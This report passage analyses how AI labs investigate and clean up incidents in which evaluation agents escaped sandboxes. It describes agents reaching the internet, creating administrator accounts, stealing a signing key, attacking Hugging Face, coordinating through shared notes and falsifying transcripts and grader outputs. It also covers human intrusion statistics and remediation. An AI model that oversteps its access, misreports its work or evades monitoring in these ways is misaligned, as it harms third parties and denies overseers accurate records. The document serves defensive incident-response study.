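Anthropic was right to include runs that were supposed to be offline. Neither it nor Irregular knew that this environment was connected to the internet, so a review limited to evaluations with official internet access would have missed every incident. The speed of the review is more concerning, because nobody can read 141,006 transcripts in two days. Software must have read most of them, and Anthropic did not publish the method or an estimate of how many incidents it might miss. Searching every run avoids sampling error, but the search can still miss bad runs. If it catches 80 percent of them, finding six suggests that it missed one or two.

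These incidents seem hard to detect. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Ordinary monitoring tools are little help because they flag both the attacks a model is supposed to make and those it isn't. Irregular also found that the evaluation with the accidental company name had affected several of its customers, so each lab's own search could uncover only that lab's share of the problem.

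The three victim organisations had not raised the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. A lab therefore cannot take a lack of complaints as a sign that its models stayed out of other organisations' systems.

The review covered hacking evaluations, so it provides Anthropic with a good deal of evidence for deciding whether to restart those, but little about training runs or the agents that staff use in their own work.

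### Seeing only part of an incident

METR's investigation was much more detailed than Anthropic's review but covered a smaller part of the problem. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. The first stray file (20 April), the internet access (26 May) and the renewed compromise (19 July) all fell outside that period. Their remit also excluded whether agents had used the board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. They could ask OpenAI for more data, and often got it, but unlike Mandiant at Grafana Labs, they could not query the company's systems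 themselves.

METR discloses these limits, and they don't undermine its findings about how the agents behaved and cooperated. But someone deciding whether to restart needs to know everything the incident touched, which this investigation was not designed to determine.

The volume of data was another problem. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI analysis, mostly by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which people could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one of them played down a plainly malicious action.

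GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. In a later investigation, a model that does not treat a behaviour as a problem when it acts may also fail to flag that behaviour when it reads about it. Repeating the analysis with a different developer's model would be an easy partial check. METR says that it could not have handled this much data without AI in the time available.

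The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The cases it found were small and obvious, but skilful falsification would be harder to spot, so the true figure may be higher. A transcript is partly the model's own record of what it did, so a model that can alter its transcript, at OpenAI or elsewhere, can hide its actions from anyone searching it. Investigators should check transcripts against records that the model could not reach, such as network logs stored on a separate system or the logs of the company it attacked. Where no such record exists, they should treat a clean transcript as weaker evidence.

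### "No evidence of access"

After a break-in, companies often report that they found "no evidence" of access to something important. In the formula's terms, they are reporting a clean search without giving d. If the logs would almost certainly have shown the access, the report is close to saying that none occurred. But d is zero if the logs could not have shown it, and the search then does not change the probability of access.

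The TanStack attack led to several such statements, including one from OpenAI. The malicious packages had reached two of its employees' devices, and the attackers had stolen credentials from some of its internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported "no evidence that OpenAI user data was accessed" and none that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property or altered its software.

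Some parts of this statement have much better support than others. The repositories had contained the certificates with which OpenAI signs its apps, so an attacker might have used them to pass off malicious software as OpenAI's. Apple examines Mac apps in a process called notarization, and OpenAI reviewed everything that had gone through it under the old certificates to look for fakes. An attacker who broke into OpenAI's repositories could not have edited Apple's records. A fake Mac app without notarization would not appear in those records, but macOS would block it by default. Windows has no equivalent step that every signed program must pass, and an attacker can sign a program offline without leaving a trace at OpenAI.

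The claim about user data is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not say which logs it had searched, what they recorded or how far back they went. It hired an outside forensics firm, which is somewhat reassuring, but its statement did not include the firm's findings. In the questions and answers below the statement, OpenAI gave a flat "No" when asked whether its products or user data had been compromised, then cited the absence of evidence, which is different from establishing that no compromise occurred. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, accepts that the company's statement matters but adds that it "has a boundary". It makes sense to treat the statement as covering only what OpenAI's logs could have shown.

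Nothing in the public record contradicts OpenAI's statement, and its wording, "no evidence", is more careful than the first response of CrowdSec, a French security company affected by the same attack. CrowdSec (2026) announced on 17 September that no client data or names had leaked. A day later it disclosed that the stolen material included the email addresses of 83 users and the names of 51 potential investors.

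CrowdSec's case also shows that a clean log doesn't rule out access. On 22 May an attacker copied about 170 of its private repositories with an access token from the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec learned of this in September, when the code appeared on a forum. According to The Hacker News, the token had left no trace in the GitHub logs that the company could check, and an examination of its developers' machines also found nothing. CrowdSec could therefore have searched its logs at any time that summer and truthfully reported no evidence of access. Only GitHub's support staff, who had access to other records, could trace the token's history.

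A lab in this position can sometimes get the missing records from a supplier, if the supplier still has them. Otherwise, it should assume the access happened and replace every credential the intruder could have reached before it restarts anything that depends on them.

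## How long intruders go unnoticed

If an intruder or model goes unnoticed for longer than the lab keeps its logs, the records an investigator needs may be gone. The length of that delay also matters after the clean-up, when the lab has to decide how many days without suspicious activity it needs before it trusts that the clean-up worked.

Security firms publish yearly figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. These figures come mostly from attacks by humans on ordinary companies, so they are only a rough guide for an AI lab.

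### What dwell time measures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. Dwell time excludes any days the attacker remains after being detected.

Several other intervals matter when deciding whether to restart. Time to contain and time to eradicate are both measured from detection, the first until containment is complete and the second until eradication is complete. Time to re-entry is measured from the end of the clean-up until the intruder or model returns.

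These intervals can differ a great deal within one incident. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs, and ten days later it was still finding a checkpoint to shut down. After the earlier rebuild, agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. Before a restart, a lab would most like to predict the time to re-entry, but the security firms report dwell time, so a lab has to start from that.

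### Fourteen days, or 122, or three

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days.

The time before detection was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. They are probably the closest human parallel to a lab's own model, because their employer gave them their access. Several went undetected for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

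Victims detected 52 percent of the 2025 intrusions themselves. They learned of another 34 percent from outsiders such as the police or a security company, and of the remaining 14 percent from the attackers, usually through a ransom note. Help Net Security reports that intrusions went unnoticed for a median of about nine days when victims detected them themselves and 25 days when they learned of them from outside, and compares the 25 days with 11 in 2024. Those two figures may not be comparable, because the 2024 figure combined ransom notes, with a median of five days, and warnings from other outsiders, with a median of 26. If the 25 days excludes ransom notes, it should be compared with the 26, and the median barely changed.

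Ransom notes also make the long-term trend harder to interpret. Mandiant's median time to detection fell from 416 days in 2011 to 205 in 2014 and 10 by 2023. Defenders have surely improved, but extortionists reveal themselves to their victims, so more extortion lowers the median even if nobody gets better at finding spies.

Times to discovery also vary widely around the median. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, 45.1 percent were discovered within a week, but 37.3 percent went unnoticed for more than 30 days, 13.4 percent for more than six months and 7.5 percent for more than a year. In 2025 the share discovered within a week fell slightly, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes an increase in intrusions that went unnoticed for between one and six months.

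Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) has a much lower median of three days. Sophos, another security company, counts from the start of an attack to its detection, which is close to Mandiant's definition. The two differ more in whose attacks they count. Of Sophos' 661 cases, 84 percent come from firms with fewer than 1,000 employees. More than two-thirds involved customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. The median was two days for these customers and five for organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident.

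That mix alone can change the reported median. Sophos' median fell from four days to two in 2024, mainly because the company added its monitored customers to the data, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks*.

A frontier lab is more like Mandiant's clients than like a small manufacturer. Its model weights are an obvious target for espionage, so it should plan for an intruder going unnoticed for 122 days unless it has good evidence that the intruder only wanted money.

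### Why the true figures may be longer

All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has detected, which are disproportionately the long ones. An intruder who got in during 2025 and is discovered in 2028 does not appear in the 2025 data, and one who is never discovered does not appear in any year's data.

The starting dates are uncertain too. Mandiant could not determine how the attacker got in for 34 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Without the entry point, investigators can only date the intrusion from the earliest trace they found, which may be later than the actual break-in.

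Mandiant's data is also biased in the other direction. Companies tend to hire an outside firm when an incident is serious, so an intrusion that a company's own staff catch and fix in an hour is unlikely to be counted. The true median could therefore be above or below 14 days, but the reported share of very long intrusions is probably too low.

Nobody has comparable statistics for AI agents, which probably behave differently from spies. Spies try to stay quiet, whereas OpenAI's agents were so active that they brought down the package service they had taken over. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to fool automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. That should make agents easier to catch than spies, but an agent's activity in a hacking test is also easier to explain away.

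Mandiant's definition also assumes that the attacker is present the whole time. An agent is gone when its run ends, but the files it wrote can remain. The signing key stolen on 13 July was still in storage six days later, when agents from a different run and model found it. A lab that stopped counting at the end of the first run would have missed the danger from the stored key.

### Intrusions older than the logs

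Some intrusions begin before the victim's oldest surviving record. The main recent examples involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (in conventional security, a program that gives an intruder a way back in). These intrusions lasted an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. The 393-day figure is evidently a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14-day median. But a company with 90-day logs can't see how an intruder got in if the intrusion lasted anywhere near 393 days.

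*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains why BRICKSTORM is so hard to find. Attackers install it on network appliances, such as routers and the devices through which employees connect from home. These appliances have little storage and cannot run the usual security software. The program runs in memory, so it leaves few files to examine, and it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. A lab that rebuilt all its servers could still have an intruder in the equipment connecting them.

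Even for espionage in general, 90 days of logs is too little. If the median intrusion goes unnoticed for 122 days, more than half began before the oldest entry in a 90-day log. Many organisations keep logs for far less time. Sophos reports that cases in which logs were missing because of short retention doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that kept records for seven days by default or, in some cases, 24 hours.

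Logs also keep expiring during the investigation unless someone suspends automatic deletion. After a month, a log with 90-day retention reaches back only 60 days before the alert.

The incidents of 2026 came close to the limit of 90-day retention. The first stray file that OpenAI has confirmed in Artifactory dates from 20 April, exactly 90 days before the alert of 19 July. With 90-day logs, investigators who started a day or two after the alert would have missed the file. Anthropic's earliest incidents also date from April, and it identified them on 24 July. A lab that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would by that date have lost everything from before 25 April.

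For an outside intruder, the distribution of dwell times gives a rough idea of how far back an investigation should look. On Mandiant's 2024 figures, a search of the last 30 days would miss the beginning of 37 percent of intrusions, a search of the last six months would miss 13 percent, and a search of the last year would miss 7.5 percent. A year seems a reasonable minimum for a frontier lab, but the lab can search that far back only if it decided to keep the logs long before the incident.

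A lab knows when it first gave its own models the access they misused, so it doesn't have to estimate how far back to search from other companies' statistics. If agents have been able to write to a shared service since a certain date, the search should go back to that date. Anthropic has run hacking evaluations since February 2025, so a full review of them would have to cover about 17 months. That is a lot of transcripts, but software can do the first pass.

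### Alerts that nobody understood

In the lab incidents, somebody often saw a sign of trouble long before anyone understood it. The table lists when each happened, with the time since the event in brackets. For the message board, it uses the time responders shut the board down as the time OpenAI understood it.

| Event | First sign | When the lab understood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first stray file, 20 April | Staff saw agents using a message board around 26 May (about 36 days) | 20 July (91 days) |
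| OpenAI: agents gain administrator access, 26 June | Alert on 27 June (about 1 day) | 5 July (9 days) |
| OpenAI: agents back on the internet, 8 July | Alert on 19 July (11 days) | 20 July (12 days) |
| OpenAI: first commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July (5 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| Anthropic: earliest incidents, April | Suspicious transcripts found on 23 July (12 to 16 weeks) | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks) |

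A security firm's statistics would count the incident in the second row as a very fast detection, because a monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day of the compromise. The median for intrusions that victims notice themselves is nine days. But OpenAI took eight more days after the alert to recognise that somebody had administrator-level control. A lab that reports only the time to the first alert can therefore appear much safer than it was.

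In the fourth row, the first sign was a public announcement by the victim. The connection to OpenAI's agents became clear only on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI was somewhat lucky to make the discovery when it did, because the alert that started its investigation was about activity unrelated to Hugging Face.

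During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. PyPI removed the package automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only through its own review in July.

How long an intrusion went unnoticed also depends on which event counts as its start. In OpenAI's incident, the alert on 27 June came 68 days after the first stray file, 32 days after agents first used a flaw to reach the internet, and about one day after they gained administrator access. Agents could write files without using a flaw, so it is debatable whether the first file, on 20 April, was the first compromise. That date is still the most useful for deciding when to restart, because the stray files became the message board that agents later used to share credentials.

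These few delays come from two labs, and several are from the same incident, so averaging them would be a mistake. Some are about as long as Mandiant's figures, but often for a different reason. Spies go unnoticed because they hide, whereas people at OpenAI saw the activity but did not recognise what it meant, and keeping more logs would not have fixed that.

### How many quiet days are enough

After a clean-up, a lab may set a watch period of closer monitoring that should reveal any returning activity. It can use dwell times, which measure how long intruders go unnoticed, to estimate how strongly a watch period with no detections suggests that the clean-up worked.

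Suppose an intruder has survived the clean-up, and that staff have the same chance of noticing the intruder on every day of the watch. Dwell times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the median dwell time is m days, the chance that the intruder is still unnoticed after t days is

2^(−t/m)

A 14-day watch would miss half of intruders with a 14-day median, and about 92 percent of those with a 122-day median.

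| Length of watch | Missed, if the median is 14 days | Missed, if the median is 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 92% |
| 30 days | 23% | 84% |
| 90 days | 1% | 60% |
| 180 days | Under 0.1% | 36% |

To reduce the chance of missing an intruder to 10 percent, the lab would have to watch for about 47 days in one case and 405 in the other. No frontier lab would stop work for 405 days just because an intruder might still be present.

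The assumption behind this calculation is crude, and Mandiant's own data contradict it. The median intrusion in 2024 went unnoticed for 11 days. From that median, the formula predicts that 15 percent of intrusions go unnoticed for more than 30 days and about one in 100,000 for more than six months. The actual shares were 37 percent and 13 percent.

The formula fails because it treats all intruders as equally easy to notice. A month without signs mostly rules out intruders that the lab would have caught soon anyway. Suppose a hidden intruder is equally likely to be noisy, with a median time to detection of 14 days, or quiet, with a median of 122 days. If 30 days pass without a sign and the intruder is still there, the chance that it is the quiet kind rises from 50 to 79 percent.

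Dwell times reflect companies' normal monitoring, so staff who are watching closely should find an intruder sooner. But an intruder who has just lost access knows that staff are watching and can wait, which could delay detection.

An active search can find an added account or a stolen key that nobody has used for months, while a watch detects only activity. If the lab starts with a 30 percent chance that something remains, then by the formula for a clean search, a quiet 14-day watch lowers it to 28 percent if the median time to detection is 122 days, or to 18 percent if the median is 14 days. A clean search lowers it to 8 percent if the search method finds four-fifths of footholds. Anthropic's experience points the same way, since two days of searching revealed three incidents after about three months without an alarm.

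A lab that is short of time should usually spend it searching its records. Staff can watch the network while investigators do this.

Waiting is even less useful when the lab's own model caused the incident. While the agents are switched off, the lab can't learn from a quiet network what they will do when they are restarted. OpenAI could have left its hacking evaluations off for a month after the July rebuild and seen nothing suspicious on the service, and agents might still have found the next flaw a day after the restart. The lab has to run the model to learn how it will behave, starting on a small scale and somewhere it can do little harm.

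The number of runs in such a watch matters more than the number of days. At the rate Anthropic found in its hacking evaluations, a lab would need about 70,000 new runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad run. Finding none in a fortnight with a few hundred runs would be weak evidence against behaviour that rare, although such a watch could quickly expose something as common as the message board.

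### Under 13 hours

Intruders can do a lot of damage even when the dwell time is short. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents began by running code on a single worker, one of the many small units that process the company's datasets. In under 13 hours, they had administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. A dwell time that short would count as excellent in Mandiant's statistics, where the median is 14 days.

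Human attackers can be fast too. In Sophos' cases, the median attacker took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls logins on most company networks. Attackers who stole data typically did so a little over three days into the attack, less than two hours before anyone detected them.

Some criminal groups break in and then pass the access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second and more dangerous attacker may already have access. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for a scan of network ports, was the sort of minor warning this advice covers.

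Catching a problem the same day therefore doesn't justify limiting the investigation to one machine. The lab has to work out what the intruder or model could have reached in the time available, which may be everything connected to the first machine if thousands of agents were sharing what they found. It also has to be able to stop a restarted workload quickly. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July, more than two-fifths of the time its agents had needed at Hugging Face.

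## Containing an intruder or removing it

A lab that detects an incident within hours may still need weeks to find every foothold, and it has to decide what to do in the meantime. If it acts at once, it limits the damage, but the intruder may notice and return through a foothold the lab hasn't found. If it watches first, it learns more about the incident while the theft or sabotage continues. It can also contain the intruder and resume work, accepting that some footholds may remain.

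### Acting now or watching first

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) set out standard procedures for federal agencies. They make containment a high priority but warn that some intruders monitor the defenders and change their methods when they see a response. Responders should therefore learn as much as they can before acting, while considering the risk of leaving the intruder in place. They should also hide what they are doing, for example by phoning users to warn them, since an intruder may be reading the email.

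CISA gives no formula for how long to watch an intruder, but a lab can roughly compare the costs. Suppose the intruder's return would cost the lab $50 million, and another day of watching would cut the chance of missing a foothold from 30 percent to 28 percent. That day is worth about $1 million, so the lab should keep watching only if it expects the intruder to do less than $1 million of damage in that time. These numbers are invented, and a real lab would have to guess its own. A spy who has already copied everything of interest may do little further harm in a day. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face went from one worker to control of several clusters in under 13 hours, so watching them for a day would have been very expensive.

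CISA advises responders to remove an intruder in one coordinated operation, after accounting for every means of persistent access, containing the activity and collecting the evidence. Intruders often have several back doors and can "hop back into 'clean' areas" if the removal is badly organised. If staff clean one server on Monday and its neighbour on Tuesday, an intruder on the second server can reinfect the first on Monday night. After the removal, staff keep looking for signs of re-entry. If they find any, they contain the activity and return to the investigation.

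### How Barracuda's intruders responded to the clean-up

Barracuda sells an appliance that screens its customers' email for malware. In October 2022, spies began breaking into these appliances by emailing attachments designed to make the appliance run the spies' commands when it scanned each file. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) attributes the campaign to a group working for China. Barracuda discovered the activity on 19 May 2023, more than seven months after it began, and sent out a fix the next day, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

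Barracuda then began sending patches to remove the intruders' malware. Within about a day, the intruders had altered the malware to stop the patches from working properly and added new ways of staying on the appliances. From 22 to 24 May, they were active against victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June, Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances "regardless of patch version level". The intruders then quickly installed another backdoor on selected targets. According to TechTarget, Mandiant believes they had prepared for the clean-up in advance.

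The original fix seems to have closed the entry route. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Barracuda and Mandiant found no evidence that anyone successfully exploited the flaw after 20 May. But the fix did not remove intruders who were already inside.

Barracuda had good reason not to watch the intruders for longer. Waiting would have left its customers exposed, and it could not patch machines around the world in secret. It would probably have done better to tell customers to disconnect affected appliances before trying to clean them. Disconnection also alerts an intruder, but it prevents the intruder from responding through that machine. However, customers would have lost their email screening for a while, and on 20 May Barracuda did not yet know how quickly these intruders could adapt.

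Replacing the appliance was not always enough either. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders had copied customers' security certificates and had moved from some appliances into the networks behind them. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) urged customers to search for further malicious activity, especially those who had used privileged company credentials to manage the appliance. An intruder who has stolen such a credential can still use it long after the appliance has been replaced.

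### One coordinated removal after SolarWinds

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. They used it to enter several US government agencies and then got into the systems that control logins. CISA's guidance for leaders, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), warned that removing the intruders would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex", but leaving them in place risked long-term, undetected spying.

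Two months later, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) gave agencies a detailed plan in three phases. In the first, staff work out which systems trust one another, trace stolen credentials and reduce the number of ways in and out. If they cannot confirm that all credential activity was innocent, they must assume the intruders had the most powerful credentials on the affected server. The removal follows in a fixed order, which in outline is:

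1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Replace the key behind the network's login tickets, twice.
3. Remove the malware already found, and reload trusted software on network devices.
4. Rebuild the machines the intruders altered.
5. Regain control of administrator accounts, then change every password and other secret.
6. Separate the cloud systems from the office network and clean them.
7. Reboot everything and check that staff have completed each step.

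The order of the clean-up steps matters because an intruder who is still connected can watch the work and interfere with it. Changing passwords too early can also fail, since any remaining malware can capture the new ones.

CISA expected the network to be offline for three to five days, but the preparation took far longer. CISA published the plan in May 2021, five months after it began responding to the incident, and set a deadline of 16 July, or 90 days from the discovery of further activity. Intruders who were still inside could have kept reading government documents in the meantime. CISA accepted that risk because it believed a partial clean-up would fail against this group.

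An agency could avoid a full disconnection if it could identify all the compromised machines and accounts "authoritatively and comprehensively". Few agencies probably met that standard, because an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user. Similarly, a lab can keep most of its research running during a clean-up only if it knows how far the incident spread.

In the third phase, staff tell senior leaders what remains undone and how much risk they think is left. Leaders then decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect, and monitoring continues for weeks because these intruders had shown "extreme patience". The plan is for one very capable adversary, and CISA gives no figures on how often it worked.

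### Keys that create other credentials

The login-ticket key comes near the top of the list because whoever holds it can create new credentials. On a typical company network, Active Directory gives each user a ticket at login, and other services accept the ticket instead of requiring a password again. Active Directory protects these tickets with the key of an account called krbtgt. An intruder with that key can forge a ticket for any user, even after that user changes their password.

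Staff have to reset this key twice. Active Directory keeps the previous key as well as the current one so that people who are already logged in can continue working, which means the stolen key still works after a single reset. Staff also have to wait for the first reset to reach every server before they begin the second.

The SolarWinds intruders also attacked single sign-on, in which one system verifies a user's identity and other systems accept the result. If an agency found signs of this, or of stolen administrator credentials, CISA told it to treat everything that relied on those logins as compromised. Correcting individual accounts would probably not remove the intruders. The agency had to rebuild the services that issue identities, and in many cases rebuilding the whole environment was safest.

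A lab should therefore first replace any key that can create credentials, and treat everything made with the old key as invalid. The signing key that OpenAI's agents stole from Artifactory on 13 July could create credentials.

### Cleaning, rebuilding and replacing

Responders can clean a machine by deleting the malicious files and accounts they have found. This is quick, but it leaves any foothold they missed. They can instead reimage the machine, which means wiping the disk and installing a trusted copy of the software. This also removes undiscovered footholds on that disk. CISA recommended reimaging any machine the SolarWinds intruders had altered, but said this might not be necessary where they had only read data. Skipping those machines saves a lot of work, provided the records are good enough to show which machines were altered and which were only read.

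A rebuild can still fail if the intruder has altered the trusted copy or a part of the machine that the rebuild does not change. CISA requires responders to rebuild the hardware when an incident involves rootkits, which are malicious programs that alter the operating system to hide themselves and other programs. The intruders in the Barracuda incident used a rootkit to hide their malware from the list of running programs.

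A 2024 dispute over Ivanti Connect Secure shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rebuild has worked. The appliance lets employees reach their company's network from outside, and its factory reset reinstalls the software from a copy stored on the appliance itself. Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Cutting Edge, Part 3* that suspected Chinese spies had designed malware to plant itself in that copy, so that the reset would reinstall the malware too.

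The observed attempts failed because of a mistake in the malware. It tried to unlock the stored factory version with the encryption key of the software version then running, but the two versions have different keys on any appliance that has been updated at least once. Mandiant and Ivanti examined an appliance after a reset and found no evidence of the malware.

Two days later, CISA (2024) and partner agencies warned that an intruder might keep full control of an Ivanti appliance even after a factory reset. The full advisory, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), also reports that attackers could deceive both of Ivanti's tools for detecting altered files. Ivanti replied that CISA had produced the technique for surviving a reset in a laboratory and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. Ivanti believed that an intruder who tried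 it remotely would lose the connection and fail to stay on the appliance.

Both sides could be right. Ivanti fairly pointed out that nobody had seen a successful case. But the failure that Lin and colleagues describe depended on the appliance having been updated, and on a mistake the spies could correct. Mandiant and Ivanti examined an updated appliance, so their test did not cover the more dangerous case of an appliance that had not been updated.

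The detection tools could not settle the matter either. The intruders kept an encrypted copy of one backdoor in a folder that the built-in tool did not scan. They could activate it and hide it again between scans, which ran every two hours by default. Attackers still try to hide on these appliances. In October 2026, *Hacker targets Ivanti Connect Secure in chained exploitation* (Jones, 2026) described one who was removing forensic evidence after an attack.

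A frontier lab should probably follow CISA's more cautious advice, because spies have good reason to target it. The lab should reinstall from a copy that the intruder could not have changed, or replace the device if that is not possible. For a small company with little to attract a spy, a factory reset and an update may be a sensible compromise.

### OpenAI's clean-up from 19 July

OpenAI's second clean-up went much further than the one from 5 to 7 July. The table sorts the main steps OpenAI reports and lists closing an entry route under eradication.

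| Step | Type | What it left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | Containment | Everything the agents had left behind |
| Shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had created | Eradication | Credentials the agents had already taken |
| Deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Eradication | The signing key, which could create more |
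| Disabled 311 package repositories that agents used for messages | Containment | The messages, until OpenAI rebuilt the storage |
| Denied all outbound network access from research sandboxes | Containment | Footholds inside the network |
| Closed two routes to administrator control | Eradication | Flaws nobody had found |
| Reimaged the compromised machines it knew of | Eradication | Compromised machines it did not know of |
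| Began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage | Eradication | Anything outside those systems |
| Blocked Artifactory, then removed it from the sandboxes | Containment, then eradication | Other shared services |

OpenAI was clearly right to stop the runs first, and it would have gained a lot by doing so sooner. More than three hours after the alert of 19 July, but before the shutdown, agents took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. Responders would have prevented both by stopping every suspect run within an hour of the alert.

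Once OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the sandboxes, agents there could no longer use the stolen signing key. But agents had also read 956 secrets on 19 July, and many of these presumably gave access to other systems, so removing Artifactory would not have made them useless. OpenAI very likely replaced the secrets, but did not say so in its report.

Rebuilding the storage also mattered because, on 9 July, agents had tricked Artifactory into storing their own container image (a packaged set of software) under the name of one that the evaluations trusted. If OpenAI had started or restarted a test machine that used the image, the agents' software could have run automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. But a lab could switch off every agent, wait for a month and still run software planted this way when it restarted its evaluations.

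The agents may also have let outsiders in. On 19 July they set up connections from the internet that potentially exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI took steps to prevent new connections of this kind but does not say whether anyone used the existing ones. If someone did, OpenAI would also have had a human intruder, whom it could not have removed by switching off its models.

### METR's stolen key

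METR (2026) describes a much smaller clean-up of its own. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented machine. A flaw in the software, which AI had largely written, switched off the login check and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. The attacker then added a login key to the machine to keep access to it, and spent three weeks using the models. The usage was worth about $600,000 and was covered by credits the developer had given METR for free.

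When METR traced the usage to the machine, it cut off all the researcher's access, stopped the machine and copied its disk as evidence. It replaced every credential on the machine, then copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and did its own compromise assessment. METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key.

METR could be thorough because the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the machine was not part of METR's own infrastructure. It could discard everything the attacker might have touched without stopping its other work. Stopping the machine ended the attacker's access to it, but the stolen model key still worked from anywhere, so METR also had to replace the key. OpenAI faced the same two problems on a far larger scale, in systems shared across much of its research.

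### When the lab can switch the intruder off

The danger of alerting an intruder mostly disappears when the intruder is a model the lab can switch off, because a model that is not running cannot move to another foothold or delete its logs. OpenAI could safely start deleting accounts within hours, before it knew how far the incident had spread. Acting as quickly against the SolarWinds intruders might have prompted them to switch to other back doors.

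This only works if the lab stops every copy at about the same time. Agents that share a message board can warn one another or notice that the others have gone quiet. They can also wait. On 13 July, before the attack that got them Artifactory's signing key, OpenAI's agents had a working method ready but waited until other agents signalled them. A lab that stops a few agents and keeps watching the rest should expect the rest to react.

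Programs that a model has installed elsewhere can also keep running after the model stops. At Hugging Face, agents installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Switching off the agents would have stopped them from sending commands, but the script would have kept checking, and anyone else able to write to the dataset could have taken control of the script.

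A lab also has less to gain from watching a model in action than from watching a human spy, because it already has transcripts of what its agents did and often of their reasoning. It can also copy the affected systems, isolate the copy, and run the model there to see what it tries. The model may not repeat what it did, and transcripts can be false or incomplete, but this is a much safer way to learn than leaving thousands of agents running on a real network.

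Shared storage can make a model harder to deal with than a person. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. They needed no memory of earlier runs because they could read each other's notes. Shared storage also allowed an agent on 19 July to use a key that agents running on a different model had stolen six days earlier.

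A human intruder remembers the network after losing access to it, while a newly started agent has only the information in its weights and what it can find around it. Deleting the notes can therefore remove knowledge that the lab could never remove from a person, although anything the model learned in training remains. Finding all the notes is difficult. OpenAI's agents had also stored credentials and other files in an account on an outside service and in public Hugging Face repositories. As long as copies like these may survive, the lab needs to keep restarted agents off the internet, even if its own storage is clean.

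### Restarting on containment alone

A lab can reasonably restart a workload before eradication is complete if a remaining foothold could not affect it. An example is a training job on newly built machines, with its own credentials, its software already installed and no route to the internet or the old cluster. An implanted program may remain in the old cluster, but it and the job cannot reach each other. The lab can describe the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. A hacking evaluation that uses the same package service as before does not meet this condition.

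Containment also must not rely on anything the agents can attack. In early July, it depended on Artifactory, which agents had already broken into once. OpenAI has since adopted two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, with controls to stop a workload from changing its own limits. This is a much better basis for a restart because an agent would now have to defeat both layers, though a flaw in something the layers share could still undermine both.

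Containment alone is not enough if an intruder may still hold a key that can create credentials, because the intruder could then enter the new systems as a legitimate user. It is also not enough if the restarted job would load software, data or model weights that the intruder could have altered. Keeping a human spy out of the training cluster does not protect a lab's weights if the spy may still have access to the systems that store them.

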